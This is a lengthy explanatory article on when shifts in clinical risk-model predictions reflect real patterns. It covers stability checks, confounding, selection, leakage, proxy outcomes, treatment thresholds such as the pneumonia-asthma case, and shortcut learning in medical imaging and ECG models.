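Refitting the same type of model leaves some arbitrary choices untested. In the example with conditions A and B, every refit of the model that multiplies odds would give about 35% if the data set were large, because the rule for combining the conditions never changes. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison with another type of model of similar accuracy.

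Refitting can also make predictions more stable. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports a training method that penalises instability. In SUPPORT, a data set of seriously ill hospital patients, 57.7% of an ordinary model's predictions differed significantly from the median prediction of 200 refitted models. The new method reduced this to 40.2%. Averaging many refitted models left almost no such differences, partly because an average of refits is usually close to their median.

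### Adding a column of noise

If the developers retrained the model with a new input, they can compare the shift with what a useless input would have produced:

1. Take the column of values for the new input and shuffle it among the training patients. This keeps the same mix of values but removes any link with the outcome.
2. Retrain the model with the shuffled column in place of the real one, using a fresh seed and otherwise the same procedure.
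3. Enter the patient's own value for the new input, calculate her risk, and subtract the old prediction.
4. Repeat with a few hundred different shuffles and count how often the shift is at least as large as the real one.

If 30 of 200 shuffled columns move the patient's risk by 8 points or more, an 8-point shift from the real column is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. If only one does, the evidence is much stronger. With 40 marked patients, shifts from the useless blood marker in the example would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a fall from 10% to 5% would be unremarkable. With 4,000 marked patients, the standard deviation would be about half a point.

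Shuffling also removes the new input's correlations with the other inputs. If an input overlaps heavily with one already in the model, as complicated hypertension does with heart failure, its weight is harder to estimate than that of an unrelated column. The shuffled columns may then move predictions too little, making the shift from the real input look more impressive than it should, so it is better to do both checks.

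### Testing a model that cannot be retrained

Both checks require the training data, which a hospital that bought a finished model may well not have. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only entering values and reading the output. It changes the patient's inputs to a fixed model, rather than refitting the model and predicting again for the same patient.

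The user first specifies which changes are possible. For example, a person's level of education can rise but not fall, and changing one input may change another. The software then draws many versions of the person's record that follow these rules and runs each through the model. Responsiveness is the share of versions that produce a chosen result, such as a risk above a treatment threshold. If none of 299 versions produces that result, the user can conclude at the usual 5% significance level that the true share is below 1%.

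A doctor could use the same idea to test how measurement error affects a prediction. If a blood pressure reading of 138 could easily have been 132 or 144, she can enter values across that range and see how the predicted risk changes. If the risk repeatedly crosses the treatment threshold, a shift caused by one reading is weak evidence of a real change. Cheon and colleagues also apply their method to language models, where the possible changes include misspelling or translating a prompt.

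The test shows how much the output changes, but not whether the change is too large. Cheon and colleagues point out that we often don't know the correct prediction after an input changes. They also warn that changed inputs can be unlike anything in the model's training data, which is the same problem as with rare combinations. The result depends on the list of possible changes, so they recommend repeating the test with different lists when people disagree about which changes are realistic.

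### Stable but misleading shifts

Refitting can expose only errors that vary between samples, seeds or types of model. For example, if early deaths leave hypertension codes missing from the Freiburg records, nearly every resampled data set will have the same gap, and the refitted models will keep associating the code with survival. More data will only make the association more stable. The association will also pass the noise-column check, because the code is linked with survival in the records.

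Miller and Blume acknowledge that their measures don't account for incorrect outcome labels, differences between the training population and later patients, or unmeasured confounding (a hidden factor that affects both an input and the outcome). AHRQ's negative weight for obesity comes from so many hospital stays that refitting the model would probably barely change it, whatever its cause.

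## When is a pattern real in the data but misleading for the decision?

A pattern can appear every time a model is refitted and still lead to a bad decision. A well-known example is an American project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and reanalyses one of the project's data sets, which has 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died.

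The most accurate models in a project to predict pneumonia deaths were neural networks, but the researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, which is the opposite of what doctors expect. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average.

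The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have dealt with asthma by removing that input or retraining without the asthma patients. But nobody could read the networks to see what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single weight they could see and change.

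Their worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up one curve for each input and ten pairwise interactions, each of which people can inspect as a graph. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 compared with 0.843) and contained the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that nobody on the original project had noticed.

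The asthma effect is fairly small. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the same pneumonia records that asthma reduces the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, asthma would lower the prediction to 8.9%.

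The 46 inputs don't include intensive care or any other treatment, so these records can't confirm why the asthma patients did better. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues only suspect that patients received earlier or more aggressive care.

### Two questions with different answers

Caruana and colleagues call the asthma rule "a true pattern in the training data", while Watson and colleagues call it spurious. Both descriptions are defensible, because the pattern was in the data but asthma itself did not protect anyone.

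Watson and colleagues also present the case as an example of overfitting to an unrepresentative sample. It is fair to call the sample unrepresentative, because it provides little information about patients who stay at home. But the term "overfitting" is harder to defend, since it normally means learning a pattern that is in the training data only by chance. Rule learning, logistic regression and the newer additive model all found the asthma pattern, and Lengerich and colleagues report that it doesn't depend on the type of model.

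*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) probably gives the clearest account. The model estimated patients' chance of survival with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know their chance of survival if sent home without that care. The original researchers stated that they assumed the two would be similar for patients with a low risk of dying in hospital, but this assumption failed for asthma patients.

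Some invented figures show why the difference matters:

| | Risk of death if admitted | Risk of death if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 9% | 25% |
| No asthma | 11% | 14% |

A model trained on hospital patients can learn only the middle column. A hospital that used the model to send the lowest-risk patients home would start with the asthma patients, even though admission lowers their risk by 16 points, compared with 3 for the others.

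An insurer that wants to forecast deaths among next year's pneumonia inpatients should keep the asthma rule. For 1,000 asthma patients who would otherwise have an average risk, the rule lowers the forecast from 109 deaths to 89, which is better as long as hospitals keep treating these patients the same way. If hospitals started using the model to send asthma patients home, the insurer's forecast would fail too.

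Lasko and colleagues criticise Caruana and colleagues for changing the model's asthma weight rather than pointing out that the model was built for the wrong question. This is slightly unfair, because Caruana and colleagues do say that asthma patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. But the objection to changing the weight is sound, because a weight set by hand is a guess and the weights on the other 45 inputs still reflect the risks of people in hospital. Removing the asthma input may not remove the pattern either, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs and can carry some of the same information.

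### Treatment that starts at a threshold

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. If the treatment works, the death rate can drop at that number even though patients just above it are sicker than patients just below it.

Suppose the risk of death without treatment is 20% at a creatinine level of 3.4 mg/dL and 21% at 3.6. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.) Doctors treat everyone above 3.5, and the treatment halves the risk. A model trained on these patients predicts a risk of 20% at 3.4 and 10.5% at 3.6. If a patient's creatinine rises from 3.4 to 3.6, her predicted risk falls by almost half, although her kidneys have got slightly worse. The new prediction is correct if she receives the treatment. If her doctor withholds it because the prediction fell, her risk is 21%.

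Lengerich and colleagues searched for such patterns in the pneumonia records and in three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at one hospital, collected over three decades. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. They fitted an additive model built from decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps, and compared how well a jump and a straight line fitted the outcomes at each possible threshold. They also looked for places where a rising risk began to fall, but ignored the reverse, because a low point in the middle of a curve usually marks the healthy range.

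Risk rose as blood sodium passed 145 mEq/L, as expected, but in all three versions it began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, the drop coincided with more frequent water and electrolyte replacement. For creatinine, the newest version showed the highest risk at 3–5 mg/dL and a sharp fall above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6.

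An early version had jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 that became smoother over the years, although a jump at 80 remained. The steep rise in risk with blood urea, another waste product, also shrank. Lengerich and colleagues think better treatment is the likely reason.

Lengerich and colleagues' explanation is more convincing than the intensive care explanation for asthma because the changes in risk match recorded treatment, while the asthma data include no treatment. It is also hard to see why the body itself would change at exactly 150. The creatinine result is more open to doubt. Many patients with very high creatinine may have had kidney failure for years and be less acutely ill than patients whose kidneys have just started to fail. If so, giving dialysis to more patients with moderate levels might not help them as much as Lengerich and colleagues hope. They acknowledge that only prospective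 studies could establish the cause, and that some jumps may reflect too few patients.

A doctor can apply the general idea without these methods. If a worse measurement lowers the predicted risk, she can check whether the value has just crossed a threshold at which her hospital starts treatment.

### Confounding

Confounding by admission type could explain the negative weight for complicated hypertension in the Freiburg index. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 planned admissions, of whom 2% die, and 1,000 emergencies, of whom 12% die. Staff code complicated hypertension in 300 of the planned patients and 100 of the emergencies, and the condition has no effect on survival in either group.

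Among the 400 patients with the code, 18 die (4.5%). Among the 1,600 without it, 122 die (7.6%). The code seems to reduce the risk by about 40%, but the difference disappears if the model also includes admission type.

Blood banks have a similar problem, known as the healthy donor effect. Frequent donors are less likely to have low haemoglobin, even though giving blood uses up iron. People whose haemoglobin runs low are turned away or stop donating, so the frequent donors are those who tolerate donation well.

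A confounded input can still be useful for prediction, but changing it won't necessarily change the outcome. *Prediction or causality*, a review of observational research, found that 14 of 47 prediction studies (30%) interpreted their predictors as causes. Many of these suggested changing the modifiable predictors to improve the patient's prospects.

### Selection into the data

The way patients enter a data set can also create a pattern. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women see their family doctors about a painful leg, and 40 of the men and 50 of the women have a blood clot. The doctors refer everyone with a clot to hospital. They suspect clots more readily in women, so they also refer 350 women without a clot, compared with 160 men without one.

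At the hospital, 40 of 200 men have a clot (20%), compared with 50 of 400 women (12.5%). A model trained there will correctly learn that referred men are at higher risk than referred women. A family doctor who uses the model will wrongly conclude that her male patients are at higher risk, because women are at slightly higher risk among all the patients who come to her.

Selection could also have contributed to the asthma pattern. All the patients in the pneumonia data were in hospital. If doctors admitted asthma patients with mild pneumonia but sent home similar patients without asthma, the asthma patients in the data would have been less ill on average than the others. The model's inputs include temperature, breathing rate and many blood tests, so it accounts for much of the difference in severity, but probably not all of it.

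Sending asthma patients home would be dangerous if intensive care explains their low death rate, and less dangerous if doctors simply admitted milder cases. The records can't show how much each contributed, because they don't include the treatment or anyone who was sent home.

### What blanks and orders reveal

The pneumonia data store a value as zero if nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. Most patients have a zero for blood urea, and Caruana and colleagues' model gives them a lower risk. Doctors presumably skip the test for patients who look well, so the zero contains information about the doctor's impression. This information would disappear in a hospital that tests everyone. A patient's predicted risk could rise after a normal result just because someone did the test.

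Heart rate is recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient has a recorded value between 40 and 120. If a doctor replaces the zero with a normal rate of 80, the model still returns a risk, but no patient's outcome at that heart rate supports it. Caruana and colleagues discovered the gap only because the curve for heart rate had an odd shape.

Ordinary recording mistakes can also have a large effect. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared a simple analysis of pneumonia records with a gold standard. The overall results were close, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured mortality. Some errors concerned which patients belonged in the study, and others their characteristics. Narrowing the study group helped, although the researchers warn that a much narrower group may have its own biases.

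A doctor's actions can be as informative as her omissions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order a lactate test for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 patients with an order, 40 (30%) have sepsis, so the order raises the predicted risk from 5% to 30% before the laboratory has measured anything. If a doctor ordered the test because she suspected sepsis and then treats the higher prediction as confirmation, she counts her suspicion twice.

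*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem using existing results and presents no new data. In one study it covers, of about 42.9 million hospital stays, models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team performed nearly as well as published models based on full records, even though they had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes.

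An early sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, had an AUC of 0.62 when researchers counted all its predictions before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. An updated version had an AUC of 0.82–0.92 across the evaluations, which fell only to 0.80–0.90 with a similar restriction based on the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Yang and colleagues caution that such restrictions also change which patients and predictions remain, so the fall in AUC doesn't directly measure how much the model relied on doctors' judgment.

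A model can legitimately use this information. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a scan and why. Using it becomes a problem if the hospital wants a warning before anybody suspects sepsis, because the orders don't exist yet. A model can also pick up such clues when they aren't explicit inputs, for instance by detecting from an X-ray image which machine took it.

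### Information from the future

Leakage means that the training data contain information that won't be available when someone uses the model. Lasko and colleagues describe a common form in sepsis research. Researchers use the records of patients with sepsis from admission until sepsis begins, but use the whole stay for other patients. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records without sepsis, and a model can learn to predict a low risk of sepsis after such events.

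If researchers collect most of the sick patients from one source and most of the healthy ones from another, then number them source by source, low patient numbers may go with illness. A model can then use the number to predict who is sick. It will look accurate when tested on patients held back from the same data, because their numbers follow the same order, but not when a hospital uses it on new patients.

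Leakage occurs when a model uses information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. The lactate order is not leakage, because it is already in the record when the doctor asks for a prediction. Researchers can find many leaks by reconstructing what was visible at the time of each prediction and removing everything added later. To do this, they need to know when each entry became available, which may be hours after the blood sample or examination.

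Diagnosis codes are a frequent problem because hospitals often complete them at discharge. This does little harm when the Freiburg index is used as intended, to compare groups of patients after their stays. But its developers did not fit the formula for doctors entering codes on the day of admission.

### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

The models discussed so far predict death or a diagnosed illness, but some models predict a stand-in for the outcome their users care about. A model may predict arrests because nobody can observe all crimes, or medical spending because it is easier to measure than medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input to such a model can improve predictions of the stand-in while worsening predictions of the real outcome.

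In the paper's main example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Police catch more of the offences there, so that person has probably committed fewer of them. If the area has little effect on crime, the person living there is less likely than the other to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again, and the model learns to predict arrests.

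Suppose that half of the people with a given record live in heavily policed areas, where 40% are arrested again and 28% commit another offence that would count. In other areas, 20% are arrested again and 32% commit such an offence. Arrests can outnumber offences because some arrests are mistaken. Without information about area, the model predicts 30% for everyone, which is 2 points from the true rate of offending in each group. Adding the area moves both predictions in the wrong direction, to 40% and 20%, which are each 12 points from the true rate.

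Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result that fits neatly with the earlier one about movement and uncertainty. Let M be the average squared movement when the new input is added. Let C be the average covariance between the new prediction and the true outcome among people who had the same old inputs. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If both models predict the proxy correctly, then

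change in average squared error for the true outcome = M − 2C

The new input reduces the error only if C is more than half of M. When the proxy is the true outcome, C equals M, so the error falls by M, as in the blood marker example. When C is zero or negative, the error rises if the new input changes any predictions. In the arrest example, M is 0.01 and C is −0.002, so the error rises by 0.014.

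The researchers tried this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Both models predicted a real outcome, whether the person was arrested again. One used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had actually offended again, so the researchers simulated it, varying the assumed link between area and offending. The simpler model ranked people better when those arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to offend less than others of the same age and arrest record. The larger model ranked them better when they were assumed to offend clearly more. The choice of model therefore depends on the real link, which the simulation can't establish.

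A medical example includes a measured outcome closer to the one that matters. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care using a commercial algorithm that predicts future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients tend to have lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they have less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs. The larger one used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the smaller one used 128, all about current health.

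They then checked how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places. It also selected more Black patients each time. However, the data were a synthetic version of the real records, created to protect privacy, and having three chronic diseases is only a rough measure of need. The comparison also removed 22 inputs at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse.

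A shift caused by such an input can pass every check against the recorded outcome. To find the problem, researchers need the real outcome for at least some people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller sample if collecting it for everyone is too expensive. If researchers can't get it at all, they can simulate it under a range of plausible assumptions, as with the arrests, and see whether the choice of inputs changes.

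### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

When treatment causes the problem, the most direct remedy is to predict the risk under a particular course of action. The pneumonia model would estimate the patient's risk if she is admitted and her risk if she goes home, so the doctor could compare the two.

Training one model on admitted patients and another on patients who went home isn't enough, because doctors admit the sicker ones. Suppose a region has 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, half with mild disease and half with severe disease:

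| | Admitted | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 deaths in 100 (2%) | 16 deaths in 400 (4%) |
| Severe | 48 deaths in 400 (12%) | 40 deaths in 100 (40%) |

Overall, 10% of admitted patients and 11.2% of those sent home die, so admission seems to make little difference. To correct for severity, we can calculate what would happen if all 1,000 patients received the same care. For each option, we multiply the death rate at each level of severity by the share of patients at that level, then add the results:

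risk if admitted = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%

risk if sent home = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 40% = 22%

Admission lowers the average risk by 15 points, although the raw death rates differ by only 1.2. If the doctor knows the severity of the patient's disease, she should use the figures for that level. The adjustment is needed when severity influenced past decisions but isn't an input to the final model.

For this calculation, the records must show which treatment each patient received, when it started, and everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors sent some patients home because they looked well, and nobody recorded how they looked, the estimated risk of staying home will be too low. There must also be enough similar patients under each option. If no severe cases had gone home in this example, the 40% figure would be missing, and any estimate of it would be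 a guess.

*Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* tests such methods on whether adding the protein albumin to the usual fluids reduces deaths from sepsis, a question randomised trials had already studied. The researchers used MIMIC records and specified the patients, the two treatments, the outcome (death within 28 days) and a treatment start within 24 hours of admission. As they adjusted for more confounders, their estimate moved towards the trial results.

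Allowing more time for treatment to start introduced a bias. A patient who dies on the first day can't start albumin on the third, so the treated group contains fewer early deaths whether or not albumin works.

Agreement with trials is encouraging, but it only supports the estimate of one treatment's average effect. Predicting the risk for a particular kind of patient under each treatment is harder, because the data must include enough people on both treatments for every combination of inputs. Randomised trials prevent doctors' choices from biasing the comparison, but they are often too small to give precise risks for unusual patients. Caruana and colleagues also note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise care just to get better training data.

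Researchers can't use the 14,199 pneumonia records to estimate the risk of sending an asthma patient home, because every patient in them was in hospital. They would need records of asthma patients who did go home, including how severe their pneumonia was at the time and any later deaths outside hospital. If doctors hardly ever send such patients home, there may be too few for a usable estimate.

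## Have models found real patterns that experts could not see?

Models have found real patterns that experts couldn't see, and the clearest cases come from images and electrical recordings. On the pneumonia records, models with flexible curves and interactions barely outperformed logistic regression. But an X-ray contains many thousands of pixels, which a radiologist reduces to a few sentences, so a pattern is much more likely to go unnoticed.

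Models have also appeared to detect things in images that can't plausibly be there. At first, such a result looks like a real discovery, because in both cases a model does well at a task that no expert can do. To tell them apart, it helps to check whether experts really can't do the task, how well the model works on data from elsewhere, and whether anyone has identified the signal the model uses.

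### Sex from a photograph of the eye

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors don't normally try to do this, and they knew of no sign to look for.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, tried the same task with 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. According to a review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model classified 86.5% of the Biobank photographs correctly and 78.6% of a set from elsewhere. In the outside set, it recognised 83.9% of one sex and 72.2% of the other. These two percentages add up to about 156, and guessing would give about 100, so the model clearly detected something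 related to sex. Its error rate was about 60% higher on the outside set than on the Biobank photographs.

Nobody seems to know exactly what Korot and colleagues' model detected. It relied heavily on the fovea, the small pit responsible for the sharpest vision. A similar model by Munk and colleagues, also covered in the review, pointed to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Both regions could contain information, but knowing which region a model uses doesn't tell us what differs there. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared photographs centred on different parts of the retina in 9,956 Singaporean adults, which can help narrow down the location.

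Doctors already know their patients' sex, so the discovery has little direct use, but it can help explain why a risk prediction changes. If a heart-risk model has no input for sex and a doctor adds a retinal photograph, the predicted risk may change only because the photograph reveals the patient's sex. Researchers have also predicted age, smoking and high blood pressure from such photographs. Developers can check for this by first adding all these facts to the old model, then seeing whether the photograph still changes the prediction.

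### Race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On data sets not used in training, the networks had an AUC of 0.91–0.99 for X-rays and 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans.

The researchers then tested whether other factors could explain this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95. The image models did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal findings. They also did well when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals or machines can't fully explain the result.

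Damaging the images didn't reveal the signal either. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out any anatomy. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Even with images of 4 × 4 pixels, they did slightly better than chance. Sixteen pixels can show little except brightness and a rough outline of the body, so part of the signal may be mundane. But that part can't account for an AUC above 0.95.

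Testing possible clues one at a time cannot rule out that a network combines many weak ones. Gichoya and colleagues accept that this might explain part of the result. They also mention a smaller study of 1,296 patients with an AUC of only 0.66, and suggest that its training method may have reduced performance.

The results for heart ultrasound were different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at several institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well between institutions. The networks seemed to predict race from other characteristics that happened to differ between the groups. X-rays and ultrasound show different things, so the ultrasound result doesn't refute the X-ray result, and each kind of image needs its own test.

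The pattern that reveals race in X-rays is therefore real and holds in new hospitals, but it isn't usable for most medical decisions. Gichoya and colleagues regard it as a danger, citing earlier work in which X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. A network trained on diagnoses that reflect unequal care can learn to reproduce the inequality, even without the patient's race as an input.

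### Surgical complications from a routine heart test

Many patients have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before an operation. In 2025, Technology Networks' *AI Predicts Complications From Surgery Better Than Doctors* quoted a Johns Hopkins researcher as saying that an ECG contains prognostic information "not identifiable by the naked eye". The research appeared in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, and an earlier preprint gives detailed results.

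The preprint *Risk Prediction for Non-cardiac Surgery Using the 12-Lead Electrocardiogram* (Harris, Pimpalkar and colleagues, 2024) used ten-second ECGs from about 37,000 adults at a Boston hospital, recorded at least a day before major surgery. It compared its networks with the Revised Cardiac Risk Index, which counts six risk factors, and with a model that used only conditions from the Elixhauser list. The table gives the AUCs.

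| Inputs | Heart attack in hospital | Death in hospital | Heart attack, stroke or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG only | 0.791 | 0.761 | 0.717 |
| Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 0.766 | 0.736 | 0.668 |
| Elixhauser conditions only | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.773 |
| ECG and clinical facts | 0.858 | 0.899 | 0.835 |

According to the preprint's abstract, all the ECG models were significantly better than the index, but in its results the ECG-only model was significantly better only for the combined outcome in the last column. A plain list of the patient's illnesses predicted heart attacks as well as the ECG did, and predicted the other two outcomes better.

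The model with both kinds of input was clearly the best, but this doesn't show how much the ECG contributed. That model also used the patient's age, sex and type of admission, and the comparison tables don't include a model with those clinical facts alone. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether adding an ECG should change a patient's predicted risk.

Two details of the method could also have inflated the results. To avoid leakage from diagnosis codes, Harris and colleagues removed four conditions that the operation might have caused, such as heart failure. But they kept paralysis, which can result from a stroke after surgery, and stroke was part of the combined outcome. They also used the ECG with the highest predicted risk when a patient had several. Patients with more ECGs had more chances of a high score, so the score may partly reflect how often doctors had ordered the test.

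The best evidence for a hidden signal comes from ECGs that the recording machine's software had labelled normal. In this group, patients whom the network rated as high-risk had about nine times the odds of a heart attack (interval 2 to 19) and seven times the odds of death. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, describes an older study of more than 2.3 million ECGs in which a model could also predict death within a year, even when doctors had read the ECG as normal.

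This finding shows that the word "normal" leaves out useful information, but it doesn't prove the review's claim that the models detect complex patterns that standard readings can't measure. A resting heart rate of 60 and one of 95 are both normal, so a model could learn something from a "normal" ECG just by using the exact rate.

To find out what their network had learned, Harris and colleagues trained a second network to alter an ECG just enough to change the predicted risk while keeping the ECG realistic. The high-risk version of one patient's ECG had a slightly slower spread of the electrical signal through the heart's main chambers, no visible P waves (the small bumps before each beat) and a lowered segment after each beat's main spike. Cardiologists already look for all of these, so at least some of the pattern is visible to the naked eye. A model based on nine standard measurements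 from the recording machine reached an AUC of only 0.687 for heart attack, which suggests that the network used more than those measurements.

Harris and colleagues tested the network on later patients from the same hospital, but not at another hospital. In those later patients, the six-item index had a higher AUC for heart attack than the ECG alone (0.827 compared with 0.775), although the difference may be due to chance. They also retrained PreOpNet, an earlier network described in *Electrocardiographic Deep Learning for Predicting Post-Procedural Mortality* (2022), which reports its performance at three American medical centres. With the Boston data, PreOpNet's AUC for death was 0.659, lower than the index's. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced ECG score for perioperative risk assessment in non-cardiac surgery* (2026) evaluates another ECG score in 46,135 adults.

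The news article also reports that the combined model predicted complications "with 85% accuracy". This figure is easy to misread. Of 1,000 patients like those in the study, about 66 would have a heart attack, stroke or death. At the 5% risk threshold that Harris and colleagues used, the model would flag 388 of the 1,000, including 56 of the 66. About six out of seven flagged patients would have none of these complications.

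### Knee pain, beer and refried beans

Experts miss some patterns only because they don't record them. Radiologists usually summarise knee arthritis with a five-level grade. As *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* explains, this grade compresses the width of the joint space, bony spurs, alignment and changes in the surrounding bone into a single number. A network could predict more than the grade does by using features that any radiologist can see.

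In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict how much pain patients reported, so that it wouldn't just copy radiologists' grades. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the purpose as remedying health disparities. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a study with this design that used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation, all from the multicentre Osteoarthritis Initiative. The researchers examined how much of the difference in average pain between racial or socioeconomic groups remained after accounting for arthritis severity. If less of the difference remains with the network's measure of severity than with the radiologists' grade, the grade is probably missing a cause of pain.

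However, knee X-rays from the same project also contain information about where they were taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. Members of the same group also trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people drink beer or eat refried beans, although nobody believes that eating beans changes how a knee looks on an X-ray.

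A network can make such a prediction just by recognising the centre. Suppose that 70% of patients at one centre drink beer, compared with 40% at another of the same size. A network that recognises the centre can answer "yes" for everyone at the first and "no" for everyone at the second, and be right 65% of the time. Pain could vary between centres in the same way. Testing on held-back patients from the same centres wouldn't expose this shortcut, just as it wouldn't when patient numbers reveal the source. Training the network without one of the centres and then testing it there would be a better check.

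### Pneumonia and the hospital

Chest X-rays are the standard example of this problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, trained networks on different combinations of them, and compared the networks' performance at hospitals included in the training data and hospitals that were not. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, the networks predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-rays came from, and later COVID-19 models did much the same.

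A network that recognises only the hospital can appear to predict pneumonia well. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have pneumonia, compared with 10 of 1,000 at another. The network gives everyone at the first hospital a risk of 30% and everyone at the second a risk of 1%. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated in both hospitals, and its AUC for all 2,000 patients is 0.78. But its AUC within either hospital is 0.5, because everyone there has the same predicted risk.

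Researchers can check for the shortcut by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital, testing the network at a hospital that was not in its training data, or training a network to identify the hospital. If a network can identify the hospital, the shortcut is available, though the pneumonia model may not be using it.

Testing at a new hospital won't expose every shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists networks that detected a collapsed lung by recognising the chest drain doctors had inserted to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use these drains, so the shortcut could work well in many places but fail for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Researchers have to test these networks on patients without a drain. They can also add or remove one feature in the image and see whether the prediction changes, as *RoentMod* does with chest X-rays.

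### Turning a signal into something people can test

A network that predicts well at several hospitals may contain a discovery, but so far only the network can use it. To turn it into a hypothesis that other people can check, researchers have to do roughly the following:

1. Find which part of the input changes the prediction, by hiding or editing parts of it or by examining the network's internal values.
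2. Describe that feature precisely enough to measure it without the network.
3. Use the measurement alone to predict the outcome in people who played no part in finding it.
4. Add the measurement to what doctors already know about the patient and see whether the predictions improve.
5. Look for a mechanism, or a confounder that would explain the relation.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* goes through the first three steps. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, examined Pleiades, a large model that analyses DNA fragments floating in the blood. Another company, Prima Mente, had developed Pleiades and used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

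The researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier work had linked to Alzheimer's. They separated the model's internal values into simpler components and calculated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had linked fragment length to cancer, but apparently not to Alzheimer's.

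The researchers then no longer needed the large model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. With only 81 people, many of these would separate patients from healthy people by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the selection on 100 resampled data sets and kept the 11 measurements chosen at least 90 times. This only partly protects against chance findings, because all 100 data sets come from the same 81 people.

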